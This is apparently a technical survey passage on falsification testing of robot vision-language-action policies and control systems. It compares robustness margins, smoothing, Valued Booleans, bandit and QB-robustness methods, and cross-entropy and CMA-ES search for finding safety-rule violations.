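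A rule can also include a time limit. Mensah and Kress-Gazit did this for a task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. Two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 50 of their 50 rollouts, respectively. Of those successes, 42 and 47 broke a 140 N force limit, always while a finger was pressing the stove button. Some violations were brief rises in force and others were long presses. So they wrote a second rule, under which the force must stay below 280 N and must return below 140 N within half a second of exceeding it. Only 15 and 12 successes broke this rule, mostly through long presses.

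### Smoothed margins

Minimums and maximums put kinks in the margin. As C's final distance increases, the margin rises until the distance part reaches 6, then stops rising because the tilt part is now smaller. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, these nested operations and the complexity of the simulated system are why falsifiers commonly use optimizers that don't need derivatives.

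Methods that follow a gradient need a smooth substitute. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, replace the minimum of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with a weighted average:

smooth min = Σ *x*ᵢ e^(−β*x*ᵢ) / Σ e^(−β*x*ᵢ)

Small values get the largest weights, and a larger β brings the average closer to the true minimum. They set β to 30.

One system uses a vision-language model to write a signal temporal logic (STL) rule from the user's instruction. A controller then plans the arm's next few movements by minimizing an objective that increases with effort and distance from a reference path and decreases as the smoothed margin grows. Across 49 combinations of task and constraint, the robot finished the task without breaking the constraint 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a vision-language-action policy.

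Smoothing can make the margin unsound, because the weighted average is never below the true minimum and can be positive for a rollout that narrowly breaks a rule. For example, a mug that tilts to 27 degrees and ends 1.9 cm inside the edge has a true margin of min(3, −0.1) = −0.1. With β = 1 the smoothed margin is about +0.03, and with β = 30 it is −0.1. The verdict should therefore come from the exact margin, even if a smoothed one guides the optimizer.

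A smooth margin also isn't enough to get a gradient. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) computes gradients from the margin back to the policy's actions, but it needs a differentiable model of how the robot and its surroundings move. A falsifier that treats the policy and simulator as a black box has no such model, so smoothing the margin helps it little.

### What a simulator has to measure

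Margins suit manipulation tasks whose requirements concern a pose, a force or a distance. The eight families of safety rules in *SafeVLA-Bench* include limits of 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object, 5 mm on the movement of an object the robot should have left alone, and 87 newton-metres on joint torque.

Computing these margins takes little time. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit monitored 36 LIBERO tasks, evaluating the rules took about 0.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 15.7 for the policy. Extracting the quantities from the simulator took 3.3 milliseconds, and the whole control loop became 17.6% slower. Connecting each simulator's internal state to the quantities in the rules is harder, and their tool does this for nine simulators and benchmarks.

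Recording the margin of each part of a rule, not only the minimum, also helps an engineer see what went wrong without watching every video. Mensah and Kress-Gazit did this for π0.5's six bowl-stacking failures, which had all received the same partial credit. The separate margins showed whether the arms, the bowls or, in four cases, both were at fault.

These groups used margins to score rollouts from fixed lists of starting states. They didn't feed the margins to an optimizer that chose the next scene. Their results therefore show that margins can be computed for VLA policies, but not how many rollouts a margin-guided search would save.

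### Atoms that are only true or false

Simulators often report contact or a successful grasp as true or false. STL formulas can include such values as atoms, but these atoms have no distance to a boundary, so a single one can make a formula's margin uninformative.

Suppose the mug rule gets a third part, "the robot never drops the mug", and the simulator reports a drop only as yes or no. Donzé and Maler represent true as +1 and false as −1. None of the four rollouts includes a drop, so the third part is +1 each time. The margins become min(20, 4, 1) = 1 for A, min(6, 4, 1) = 1 for B, min(6, 1, 1) = 1 for C and min(3, −1, 1) = −1 for D, so they now show only whether each rollout passed or failed.

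Coding true as +∞ and false as −∞ avoids this. The margins return to 4, 4, 1 and −1, because +∞ is never the smallest part. But a drop then makes the margin −∞, and the margins of earlier rollouts don't show the grip getting weaker. A search for dropped mugs would have a plateau whichever values the engineer chose.

Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues found in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that the margin for car control models had flat regions with narrow valleys when a model's outputs were Boolean or depended closely on Boolean conditions inside the model. To avoid getting stuck, their search method restarted at random points and sometimes accepted a worse input.

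A better remedy is to replace the true-or-false atom with a measurement, where one exists. Fan and colleagues measure grasp slip as the distance the held object moves down while the gripper is touching it, with a limit of 2 cm. A slip of 1.5 cm then counts as closer to failure than a slip of 1 mm. The only scored atom they left as true or false is whether the arm touches itself. Any such contact gets the maximum severity because there is no physical depth to measure.

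The replacement has to vary in the region where the search starts. Contact force is zero whenever two objects aren't touching, so with a limit of 140 N, an arm that passes 1 mm from a glass has the same 140 N margin as one that passes 30 cm away. The gap between the arm and the glass would be a better quantity to use until they touch.

Donzé and Maler defined time robustness on true-or-false signals, so it can provide a graded margin even when a condition such as "released" is only true or false. If the robot must let go of the mug within 20 seconds, the margin is the number of seconds to spare. This margin measures when the gripper opened, but not how firmly it held the mug before that.

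### Tasks without an agreed quantity

Experts can disagree about what limit to set, even for a measurable quantity. *SafeVLA-Bench* sets its contact limit at 200 N and Mensah and Kress-Gazit set theirs at 140 N, though both cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. A contact of 170 N has a margin of +30 N under the first limit and −30 N under the second.

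The right quantity also depends on the task. Tilting an open, full bottle is dangerous, but a robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. Fan and colleagues tag each task with its properties and switch off rules that conflict with the goal. Because these rules stay off for the whole rollout, the method can miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack.

Some instructions leave open which quantity to measure. "Tidy the table" could mean that few objects are out of place, that objects are close to where they belong, or that much of the surface is clear. A robot that pushes everything into a heap in one corner does well on the last measure and badly on the first two. An engineer can pick one measure and get an exact margin, but the optimizer will search for failures by that measure, whether or not a person would call the table untidy.

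Data can supply some of the missing numbers. In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model writes rules in a form of STL that leaves limits and time windows blank. An algorithm then looks for values under which expert demonstrations satisfy the rules. This could replace a guessed tilt limit, such as 30 degrees, with one based on how people carry mugs, but a person or model still has to choose tilt as the quantity to measure.

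## When a robustness margin misleads the search

The margin can mislead an optimizer even if the engineer has chosen the right quantities and limits. The argument for using it instead of pass/fail depends on the margin changing whenever the robot's behaviour changes in a way that matters to the rule, and falling as the search parameters get closer to a failure. If both conditions hold, an optimizer that minimizes the margin should reach a failure in fewer rollouts than one that receives the same value for every pass.

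A search guided by a robustness margin assumes that the margin responds to changes in behaviour and that it falls as the search moves towards a failure. Either assumption can be false. The first depends on how the formula for the margin combines the parts of the rule, so a better formula can help. No formula can guarantee the second, because it depends on the robot and the scene.

### Masking

Rollouts A and B in the mug example both have a margin of 4, even though B tilts the mug much further. This is called masking, where one part of a rule sets the margin, so changes in the other parts don't show. As long as the mug ends 6 cm inside the edge, every maximum tilt up to 26 degrees gives a margin of 4. If the robot's weakness is tipping the mug, the margin doesn't guide the optimizer toward that failure until the tilt is within 4 degrees of the limit.

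The "always" operator causes masking in the same way, because it keeps only the margin at the worst moment. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) compares a run that comes close to breaking a rule once with a run that comes equally close twice. The second run looks more fragile, but both runs have the same margin.

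Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, show how much masking can hinder a search. They used a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission, and required that if the engine reaches 4,770 rpm, it must stay above 1,000 rpm for the next second. They started CMA-ES, the evolutionary optimizer described earlier, from 50 random inputs, and 12 runs broke the rule within 2,500 simulations. They then joined a requirement about the car's speed to the rule with "and". Any input that broke the engine rule also broke the combined rule, but no run found one. The combined margin is the smaller of the two parts' margins. The speed margin is usually in the tens and the engine margin in the hundreds or thousands, so the speed margin nearly always determines the result.

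### Dependence on units

The size of each part depends on its unit, so the choice of unit can determine which part masks the others. If the engineer measures the mug's distance in millimetres, the distance part becomes 40 for A and B, 10 for C and −10 for D. The margins change from 4, 4, 1 and −1 to 20, 6, 6 and −10. A and B no longer tie, but B and C now do, even though the robot's movements have not changed.

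Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a rule that whenever a car's engine runs above 4,000 rpm, its speed must be above 20 km/h. The rule holds if the engine is at or below 4,000 rpm or the car is faster than 20 km/h, so the margin at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,000 rpm and 50 km/h, these values are 2,000 and 30, so the margin is 2,000. It stays at 2,000 if the car slows to 25 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car's speed determines the margin only when the engine is within 30 rpm of its limit or above it. If the engineer measures engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the limit becomes 240,000, and the 30 rpm range shrinks to half a revolution per minute.

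Rescaling the signals so that all the parts have similar sizes doesn't fix this, and the bandit paper's experiments show why. One rule required a car to stay below a speed limit and its engine to stay below 4,780 rpm. Zhang and colleagues took five versions of the rule, with speed limits from 133 to 137, and multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors. They then ran Breach, a falsification tool that used CMA-ES to lower the ordinary margin, 30 times on each version. The table gives the average number of successful runs out of 30, along with the results for their own bandit method, explained below.

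| Speed multiplied by | Breach with the ordinary margin | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying speed by 10 puts both signals in the thousands, and it made Breach almost useless. The car can break the speed limit but not the engine limit, and with signals of similar size, Breach kept searching for violations of the engine limit. Dividing speed by 100 made the speed part small enough to determine the margin, so Breach searched for violations of the speed limit instead. The best scale therefore depends on which limit can be broken, which is usually what the engineer is running the search to find out.

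### Slopes that lead away from failures

The engine limit in that experiment also creates a deceptive slope. The engine part of the margin falls as the engine speeds up, but it levels off before reaching zero. An optimizer that follows this slope steadily lowers the margin while moving towards a region with no failures.

A robot can produce the same pattern. Suppose that moving the mug to the right makes the arm stretch and tilt the mug more. The margin falls, but the mug is still upright when it reaches the end of the table. If the robot fails on the left instead, where the arm hits a shelf post without any earlier change in tilt, the margin leads the search in the wrong direction.

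Eddeland and colleagues built a small test that combines a deceptive slope with a sudden failure. It has two inputs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output *y* that must never be negative. The output is

*y* = 2((*u*₁ + 1)² + (*u*₂ + 1)²)

unless both inputs reach a threshold, in which case *y* = −2(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − 5. The margin is simply *y*. With a threshold of 0.9, it is 4 when both inputs are 0, and it rises to over 14 just before the failing corner. It then jumps to −8.6. Every step towards the failures makes the margin look worse to an optimizer that is trying to lower it.

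They ran simulated annealing, an optimizer that sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck, 20 times with up to 1,000 simulations each. With the margin, it found a failure in 15 runs at a threshold of 0.7, 10 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.9. With only pass/fail, it found one in all 20 runs at every threshold. At 0.9, the pass/fail search took 373 simulations on average, while random sampling would take about 100 because the failing corner covers 1% of the input square.

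Sudden failures are common in grasping. A mug weighing 2.9 newtons, held between two fingers that each press with 10 newtons, stays put as long as the friction coefficient is above about 0.15. As the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the mug doesn't slip, so a margin based on slip distance doesn't change. The grip's reserve, which is the greatest load friction can hold minus the mug's weight, is a better margin because it falls from 7.1 newtons to 1.1 over the same range. This calculation assumes the arm is still and the fingers press evenly from the sides. Using the reserve also requires a simulator that reports contact forces.

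Signals with only a few values cause similar trouble. Ernst and Fejlek tested a rule that a car breaks only by doing three things in the same run: exceeding a speed of 50 in the first 10 seconds, using first gear in the next 10 and using fourth gear in the last 10. The gear has four possible values, so the margin is constant over large regions, and CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately. Their alternative ignores the margin. It picks random target values for the car's outputs, finds the earlier run that came closest to them and changes that run's inputs at random. This search found a violation in 9 of 10 attempts, while uniform random inputs never produced one.

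Running every second rollout on a random scene limits the damage from a misleading margin. The search then needs, on average, at most about twice as many rollouts to find a failure as a purely random search, however misleading the margin is.

### Valued Booleans

Masking is easier to fix, because the minimum causes it. In 2018 Claessen and colleagues introduced Valued Booleans, which store a truth value and a separate non-negative size. The engineer can then choose how "and" combines the sizes. Eddeland and colleagues used an additive version in falsification, with these rules for two statements of sizes *x* and *y*:

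| Truth values | Result of "and" | Size |
|---|---|---|
| both true | true | 1 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*) |
| only one false | false | the size of the false statement |
| both false | false | *x* + *y* |

When both statements are true, the additive "and" combines their values with the formula for electrical resistors in parallel, so the smaller value has the most influence but the larger one still counts. "Or" follows from "and" and "not", since "P or Q" means "not (not P and not Q)". "Always" joins all the time steps with the additive "and", adjusted so that the result doesn't depend on how finely the simulator divides time.

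The new arithmetic changes the guidance but can't turn a pass into a failure, because the truth value follows ordinary logic. Eddeland and colleagues define two useful properties for this guidance. A rule is monotonic if lowering the margin of one atom, with the rest unchanged, never raises the margin of the whole rule. It is sensitive if changing one atom's margin always changes the margin of the whole rule. The ordinary minimum is monotonic but not sensitive. The additive "and" is monotonic, and it is also sensitive when both statements are true, which is usually the case before a search finds its first failure.

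For the mug, with sizes shown as negative when the rule is broken, the two methods give these values.

| Rollout | Ordinary, cm | Ordinary, mm | Additive, cm | Additive, mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| D | −1 | −10 | −1 | −10 |

The additive values separate all four rollouts in either unit, but they don't remove the scale problem. Suppose another rollout tilts the mug to 10 degrees and leaves it 3 cm inside the edge. Its additive value is 0.95 in centimetres, which makes it look closer to failing than B, but 6.7 in millimetres, which makes it look safer than B.

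Sensitivity can also mislead the search. If a rule's two parts have margins of 4 and 4 in one rollout and 3 and 20 in another, the additive values are 2 and 2.6. An optimizer would favor the first rollout, although the second has a part closer to failing. The additive "or" also isn't sensitive when exactly one of its statements is true, so masking still affects rules of the form "if P then Q".

The experiments were mixed. The table shows successes out of 20 runs of simulated annealing, each with up to 1,000 simulations.

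| Test | Ordinary margin | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine stays below 3,500 rpm in fourth gear at 45–50% throttle | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Car stays in each new gear for one second | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Signal converter, inputs from −0.35 to 0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal converter, inputs from −0.45 to 0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The two converter tests use the same rule and model, but slightly widening the input range turned the ordinary margin from the worst of the three signals into the best. Eddeland and colleagues concluded that picking the right arithmetic in advance for a black box is very hard, and they urged other researchers to include a pass/fail baseline. This is good advice for robot policies too, because a team without that baseline can't tell whether its margin helped.

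### Bandits that choose which part to attack

Another approach is to optimize the margin of one part of the rule at a time instead of combining the parts. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of part as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to judge it while playing the best one most of the time. Here each part is a machine, and playing it means spending a round of optimization on its margin.

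The reward is what they call hill-climbing gain:

gain = (highest margin so far − latest margin) / highest margin so far

Suppose the search has lowered the engine part of the margin from 2,000 to 1,900 and the speed part from 60 to 30. Dividing each drop by its starting value gives gains of 0.05 and 0.5, so speed looks like the better target, even though it fell by fewer units. Changing rpm to revolutions per hour multiplies both the engine part's drop and its starting value by 60, so its gain stays the same.

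The better-performing version chose between the parts with a standard rule called UCB1. In round *k*, it picks the part with the largest value of

gain + *c*√(2 ln(*k* − 1) / *N*)

where *N* is how often the search has already tried that part and *c* sets how much it explores. A neglected part has a small *N*, so it eventually gets another turn.

This is enough for "always (P and Q)", because breaking either part breaks the rule. Breaking "always (P or Q)" requires both parts to be false at the same moment, so the method computes the margin of one part only over the moments when the other is false. In the engine example, it tries to lower the car's speed only when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the search has no guidance, so the method works best when each part is fairly easy to break separately.

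The bandit's success rate barely changed when the speed was rescaled, as the earlier table shows. It also helped on rules without rescaling. Across 11 groups of rules (60 versions in total), it averaged more successes than Breach in every group. But it handles only rules with two parts under one "always", and a robot's safety rules can easily have more.

### QB-robustness

QB-robustness (short for "quantitative" and "Boolean"), published in 2021, extends the idea to nested rules. The method chooses one part at each "and" or "or", then one part within that part, until it reaches a single atom. It computes a margin along this path and checks everything else only for true or false.

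When P is chosen, the score for "P and Q" is P's margin if Q is true and −∞ if Q is false. The score for "P or Q" is P's margin if Q is false and +∞ if Q is true. The method treats "always" and "eventually" as the ordinary margin does, and these two special cases of "until" are the only ones it covers.

In the mug example, choosing tilt gives values of 20, 6, 6 and −∞, so A and B no longer tie. Choosing distance gives 4, 4, 1 and −1. The method never compares degrees with centimetres, so changing a unit can't make one part mask another.

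A soundness theorem guarantees that a positive or negative score gives the correct verdict on every path, as it does for the ordinary margin. The proof starts with the atoms, for which the score is the ordinary margin. If "P and Q" has a positive score, then P's score is positive and Q is true, so both hold. If the score is negative, either P's score is negative or Q is false, so "P and Q" is false. The arguments for the other operators are similar. The search can therefore switch paths at any time without reporting false failures.

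Some paths guide the search much better than others. For a car with five gears, the gear part of the rule "gear below 6 and speed below 130" can never fail, so a path ending there is useless. A tool called ForeSee looks for good paths with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a choice of part, and each leaf is an atom. When ForeSee reaches a leaf, it runs CMA-ES for a limited number of generations on that path's score. It then rewards the path according to how far the score fell relative to its highest value. UCB1 uses those rewards to select the next path, and each later visit to a leaf continues from where the previous one stopped. The tree has one leaf per atom, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the rule.

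In 2021 ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on models of the automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control and a free-floating robot. They ran each tool 30 times on each of 30 specifications, with a limit of 900 seconds per run. ForeSee found a failure in more runs than Breach on 25 of the specifications. The difference was clearest on four of the transmission specifications, where Breach found a failure in at most two of the 30 runs and ForeSee in at least 29. Neither tool was consistently faster. When the developers rescaled the signals, ForeSee's success rate held steady, while Breach's changed sharply.

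ForeSee did worse on four rules. The difference was minimal on three of them but large on the fourth, a transmission rule labelled AT14. AT14 joins all its parts with "or", so the search has to break every part, and each one is hard to break. No single path is a good guide, and the time ForeSee spends comparing paths is wasted. A robot rule that allows several acceptable outcomes, such as placing the mug on the shelf, on the table or back in the sink, would have the same structure.

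Neither the bandit nor QB-robustness helps when the slope of a single atom's margin misleads the search. The two-input test above has only one atom, so both methods would still use the same misleading margin.

### Margins in the 2026 competition

These experiments are several years old, but their benchmarks and methods are still in use. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition in which falsification tools search for inputs that make shared models break temporal-logic rules. Eight tools took part, including ForeSee, and the organisers checked that the submitted inputs broke the rules. The benchmarks still include the automatic transmission, and some of the rules join several requirements with "and", which is where masking occurs.

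Two of the entries supplement or replace the margin of the whole run. ATheNA takes a weighted average of the margin and a score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement, such as one that favors high throttle and low brake. Its team gave the margin more than half the weight on only 7 of 29 requirements, and no weight on two requirements about how long the car stays in a gear. They wrote their scores after reverse-engineering the models. That would be difficult with a large neural network, but a roboticist could still guess that dim light or a slippery shelf is worth trying.

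The other entry, CRLFal, is new this year and trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the inputs step by step. After each step, it rewards the agent according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to breaking the rule, so the agent gets guidance during the run instead of one number at the end. The competition's models include cars, an aircraft, a steam condenser and a pacemaker, but no robot policy that works from camera images.

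## Cross-entropy and evolutionary search under each signal

The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES use the failure signal only to rank the rollouts in a batch. Doubling every margin, or adding 5 to it, leaves the order unchanged, so the search proceeds as before. Changing the unit of one part of a rule can still change the order, because of masking. Both methods need scores that differ between rollouts and put them in roughly the right order, but the scores don't have to measure the distance to failure accurately.

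### One cross-entropy update

Suppose the search varies a single parameter *x* and samples it from a Gaussian distribution. One round has four steps.

1. Draw 100 values of *x* and run a rollout at each.
2. Rank the rollouts by their failure signal, with those closest to failure first.
3. Keep the top 10% as the elite set.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread (standard deviation) match those of the elite values.

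The last step has a justification, which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues give in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005). If *p*(*x*) describes how often each condition occurs and *P* is the total probability of failure, the ideal distribution to sample from is

*g*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*P* if the robot fails at *x*, and 0 otherwise.

Every sample from *g* is a failure. Nobody can sample from *g* without already knowing where the failures are, so the method looks for the Gaussian *q* that is closest to it. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler distance:

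*D* = ∫ *g*(*x*) ln *g*(*x*) d*x* − ∫ *g*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) d*x*

Only the second integral depends on *q*. That integral with its minus sign is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name, and making it small means making ∫ *g* ln *q* large. Now take samples *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from *p*, and let *b*ᵢ be 1 if rollout *i* fails and 0 if it passes. The best *q* is then approximately the one that maximizes

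Σ *b*ᵢ ln *q*(*x*ᵢ).

This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the failing samples. For a Gaussian, the answer is their mean and variance.

The formula uses only pass/fail results. When every *b*ᵢ is 0, the sum is 0 for every *q*, so the formula gives no basis for choosing one distribution over another. Ranking avoids this by treating the elite rollouts as if they were failures, which works only if the signal distinguishes elite rollouts from the rest.

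### When every rollout passes

Suppose the mug starts *x* cm to the left of its usual spot, where *x* has a standard normal distribution. The arm clears a shelf post by 3.72 − *x* cm, and the robot fails if it hits the post, which happens when *x* > 3.72. The probability of failure is about 0.0001, so a batch of 100 rollouts contains at least one failure about 1% of the time.

With a pass/fail signal, the other 99% of batches are 100-way ties, and the outcome depends on how the software treats ties. If it sorts the batch and takes the first ten, the elite set is ten arbitrary rollouts. The mean then moves by a random amount, typically about 0.3. The variance shrinks by 10% on average, because ten points are less spread out around their own mean than the distribution they came from. The first failure takes about 100 batches to find, but after only 20 the variance has fallen on average to 12%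 of its starting value, so the search narrows around a random point without any information about where the failures are.

De Boer and colleagues' rule is safer here. It keeps every sample that scores at least as well as the cut-off, so if all 100 samples tie, all are elite and the distribution hardly changes. Another option is to skip the update. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) uses the same maximum-likelihood formula to train a controller that moves cubes. A filter accepts or rejects each of 100 samples, and if it accepts none, the distribution is left unchanged. A failure search that does this samples at random until it finds the first failure, which takes 1/*p* rollouts on average.

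Ties still matter in the batch where the first failure appears. If the elite set is that failure plus nine arbitrary passes, the refit gives a mean of about 0.4 and a spread of about 1.5, and about 1% of the next batch would fail. If the software refits to the failure alone and keeps the spread at 1, the mean becomes about 3.96 and 59% of the next batch would fail. So a pass/fail search should refit to failures only and set a minimum spread, because a single point has zero spread.

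These problems are smaller when the outcome of interest is common. If a tenth of rollouts fail, the ten elite rollouts are roughly the ones that failed, and a margin would select nearly the same set. With small batches, the outcome has to be more common. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) used CMA-ES to improve skills on a real robot, with six attempts per batch, a binary reward and the top half kept. If each attempt succeeded 10% of the time, all six would fail in 53% of batches.

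### The same search with a margin

When the search uses the margin 3.72 − *x*, every rollout has a different score, and the best 10% are those with *x* above about 1.28. A standard normal variable averages about 1.75 above that point, so the mean moves to about 1.75 after one batch. The table shows the ideal update, which is the one a very large batch would give. The spread stays at 1 in the middle columns, while in the right-hand columns the search refits it along with the mean.

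| Updates | Mean, fixed spread | Share failing | Mean, refitted spread | Refitted spread | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.5% | 1.75 | 0.41 | 0.00009% |
| 2 | 3.51 | 42% | 2.48 | 0.17 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 5.26 | 94% | 2.77 | 0.07 | practically 0 |

With a fixed spread, the second batch of 100 has about a 92% chance of containing a failure. The search would usually need 200 rollouts or fewer, compared with an average of 10,000 for random sampling.

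Refitting the spread prevents this. The elite values have a spread of only 0.41, so each update moves the mean 0.41 times as far as the one before, and the mean never gets past 1.75/(1 − 0.41), or about 2.98. After the first update, a failure is about a hundred times less likely than at the start, even though the mean has moved towards the failures. This happens with an ideal margin, which has one part, a constant slope and no noise. The search needs a graded signal to make progress before its first failure, but it can still stall if the optimizer narrows its distribution too fast.

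De Boer and colleagues observed this narrowing to a single point in many applications. They recommend smoothing, which mixes each refitted parameter value with the old one, mainly to stop the probabilities of discrete choices from getting stuck at 0 or 1. Smoothing the mean and the spread at the same rate doesn't help in the mug example, because it slows the steps and the narrowing in proportion, and the mean still stops at 2.98.

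Using different update rates for the mean and covariance does help. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) moved the mean all the way to the elite average but mixed in only a tenth of the new covariance each round. This beat using a single rate for both on two simulated tasks, a walking robot dog and a humanoid standing up. With the same settings in the mug example, the mean reaches 3.44 after two updates, and 38% of the next batch would fail.

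CMA-ES uses another remedy, measuring how far the better candidates lie from the old mean instead of the new one. For the elite set in the first batch, that makes the variance 3.25 rather than 0.17, so the distribution widens in the direction the mean moved. CMA-ES also keeps covariance information from earlier batches, which matters when the search has many parameters. De Boer and colleagues advise drawing several times as many samples as there are numbers to estimate. A full covariance matrix for 25 parameters has 325 distinct numbers, so refitting it from scratch would take well over a thousand rollouts per round.

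### Intermediate thresholds for rare failures

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate the probability of rare events, and that version includes a procedure for when the samples contain no failures. It replaces the real failure threshold with an easier one that about 10% of the current samples meet. It then refits the sampling distribution to those samples, draws a new batch and tightens the threshold, repeating these steps until it reaches the real threshold.

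This version also weights each sample by the importance-sampling ratio (or likelihood ratio) *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *q* is the distribution that produced the batch. In the mug example with a fixed spread, the margin threshold falls over three rounds from 2.44 to 0.68 to 0, and the mean moves to 1.75, 3.32 and then 3.96. The mean stops at 3.96 because that is the average *x* among real-world failures. Without weights, it would keep moving by 1.75 each round, towards collisions that are more severe and much less likely.

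A final batch gives the estimate of the failure probability:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *b*ᵢ *w*(*x*ᵢ)

Although 59% of the final batch fails, a failure at *x* = 4 has a weight of about 1/3,000, so the estimated failure probability is near 0.0001. With 1,000 final rollouts, the estimate's standard error is about 6.5% of the true value. Plain random sampling would need about 2.4 million rollouts to be as accurate.

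De Boer and colleagues report a similar reduction in samples on a small network with five random travel times. They estimated the probability that the shortest route takes longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 samples raised the threshold from 0.575 to 2. Another 100,000 samples then gave an estimate of 0.0000134 with a relative error of 3%. Ordinary simulation needed 100 million samples to match that error.

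The cross-entropy method needs a graded signal to set an easier threshold, because a pass/fail signal has no values between "pass" and "fail". A roboticist who only wants to find failures can leave out the importance weights, as the optimization version of the method does.

### Margin-guided search on control systems

The evidence that cross-entropy search works well with margins comes from older work on control systems. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, tested it on systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. They tried several sampling distributions, including one that divides the input space into cells and one that uses a graphical model to split the distribution into smaller factors. Cross-entropy search guided by the margin found violations faster and more consistently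 than the other optimizers in S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox for falsification.

One possible reason is that cross-entropy and CMA-ES learn how parameters relate to each other, whereas simulated annealing explores with little guidance, as *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) notes. But S-TaLiRo's optimizers normally minimize the margin too, so the 2012 result is mainly evidence about optimizers and doesn't show how much worse cross-entropy would have done with pass/fail.

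Later results were less encouraging for margins. In *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2018) tested three algorithms on a model of an engine's fuel control, running 50 searches with each and allowing up to 100 simulations per search. Simulated annealing guided by the margin found a violation in 9 searches, and random sampling found one in 7. The third algorithm, which tried extreme throttle settings first, found a violation in all 50 and needed six simulations on average.

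The 2026 round of the same competition allows a cleaner comparison. ForeSee uses CMA-ES as its only optimizer because its developers found it outperformed the others. When a rule has a single atom, ForeSee has no parts to choose between, so it amounts to CMA-ES on the ordinary margin. Khandait and colleagues report ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations on two such rules for the automatic transmission. For the rule "speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds", ForeSee found a violation in eight runs and random sampling found none. For the rule "engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds", random sampling found a violation in all ten runs, after 19 simulations on average, while ForeSee found one in seven runs.

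The size of the failing region explains much of the difference. Another method in the competition estimated that at most 0.06% of inputs break the speed rule, compared with more than 10% for the engine rule. A margin helps most when failures are too rare to find by chance, and it can hinder the search when they are common.

GLLMPro, a new entry, asks GPT-5 to propose inputs and normally reports the resulting margins back. On these two rules no search was needed, because GPT-5's first proposal broke the rule in every run.

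### Q-DEG: CMA-ES against VLA policies

For robot policies that work from camera images, the most detailed example is Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation), which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026. It searched for failures in three VLA policies, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO. CMA-ES varied 25 parameters and was limited to 3,200 rollouts, enough for 100 batches of eight scenes.

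Quality diversity means searching for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. Q-DEG sorts scenes by the policy's internal activations at the start of a rollout, which the developers call its "first impression" of the scene. It compresses these activations to two numbers and divides the resulting plane into a 100-by-100 grid. It aims to find the highest failure rate in as many cells as possible.

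The natural score for a new scene, its improvement on the best failure rate so far in its cell, would give CMA-ES little to rank. Q-DEG counts four failures out of four as zero, so the only possible rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Once a cell contains a scene with a rate of 0.75, no new scene can improve on it, so most scenes in a batch of eight would tie.

Q-DEG's solution, taken from an earlier algorithm called CMA-MAE, is to give each cell a threshold *t* that starts at 0 and rises slowly. A scene with failure rate *f* gets the score *f* − *t*, and the threshold then changes to

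new *t* = 0.9*t* + 0.1 × (the larger of *f* and *t*).

Suppose three scenes with a failure rate of 0.5 land in the same cell in turn. If the score were the improvement on the best scene so far, they would score 0.5, 0 and 0. With the threshold, they score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, so CMA-ES can rank all three. A scene in a little-explored cell also ranks above an equally difficult scene in a well-explored one. If no scene in a batch scores above zero, the search restarts from the most difficult scene in another cell.

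The finer scores come from each cell's history and don't measure how close the robot came to failing, so two passing scenes in new cells still tie at 0 even if the robot nearly dropped the bowl in one of them. If the search had started in a large region where every scene passed, all the thresholds would have stayed at 0, and scores would have differed only by the penalty for scenes that needed repair, which is unrelated to failure. This problem didn't arise for Q-DEG because small changes to LIBERO scenes already made the policies fail fairly often.

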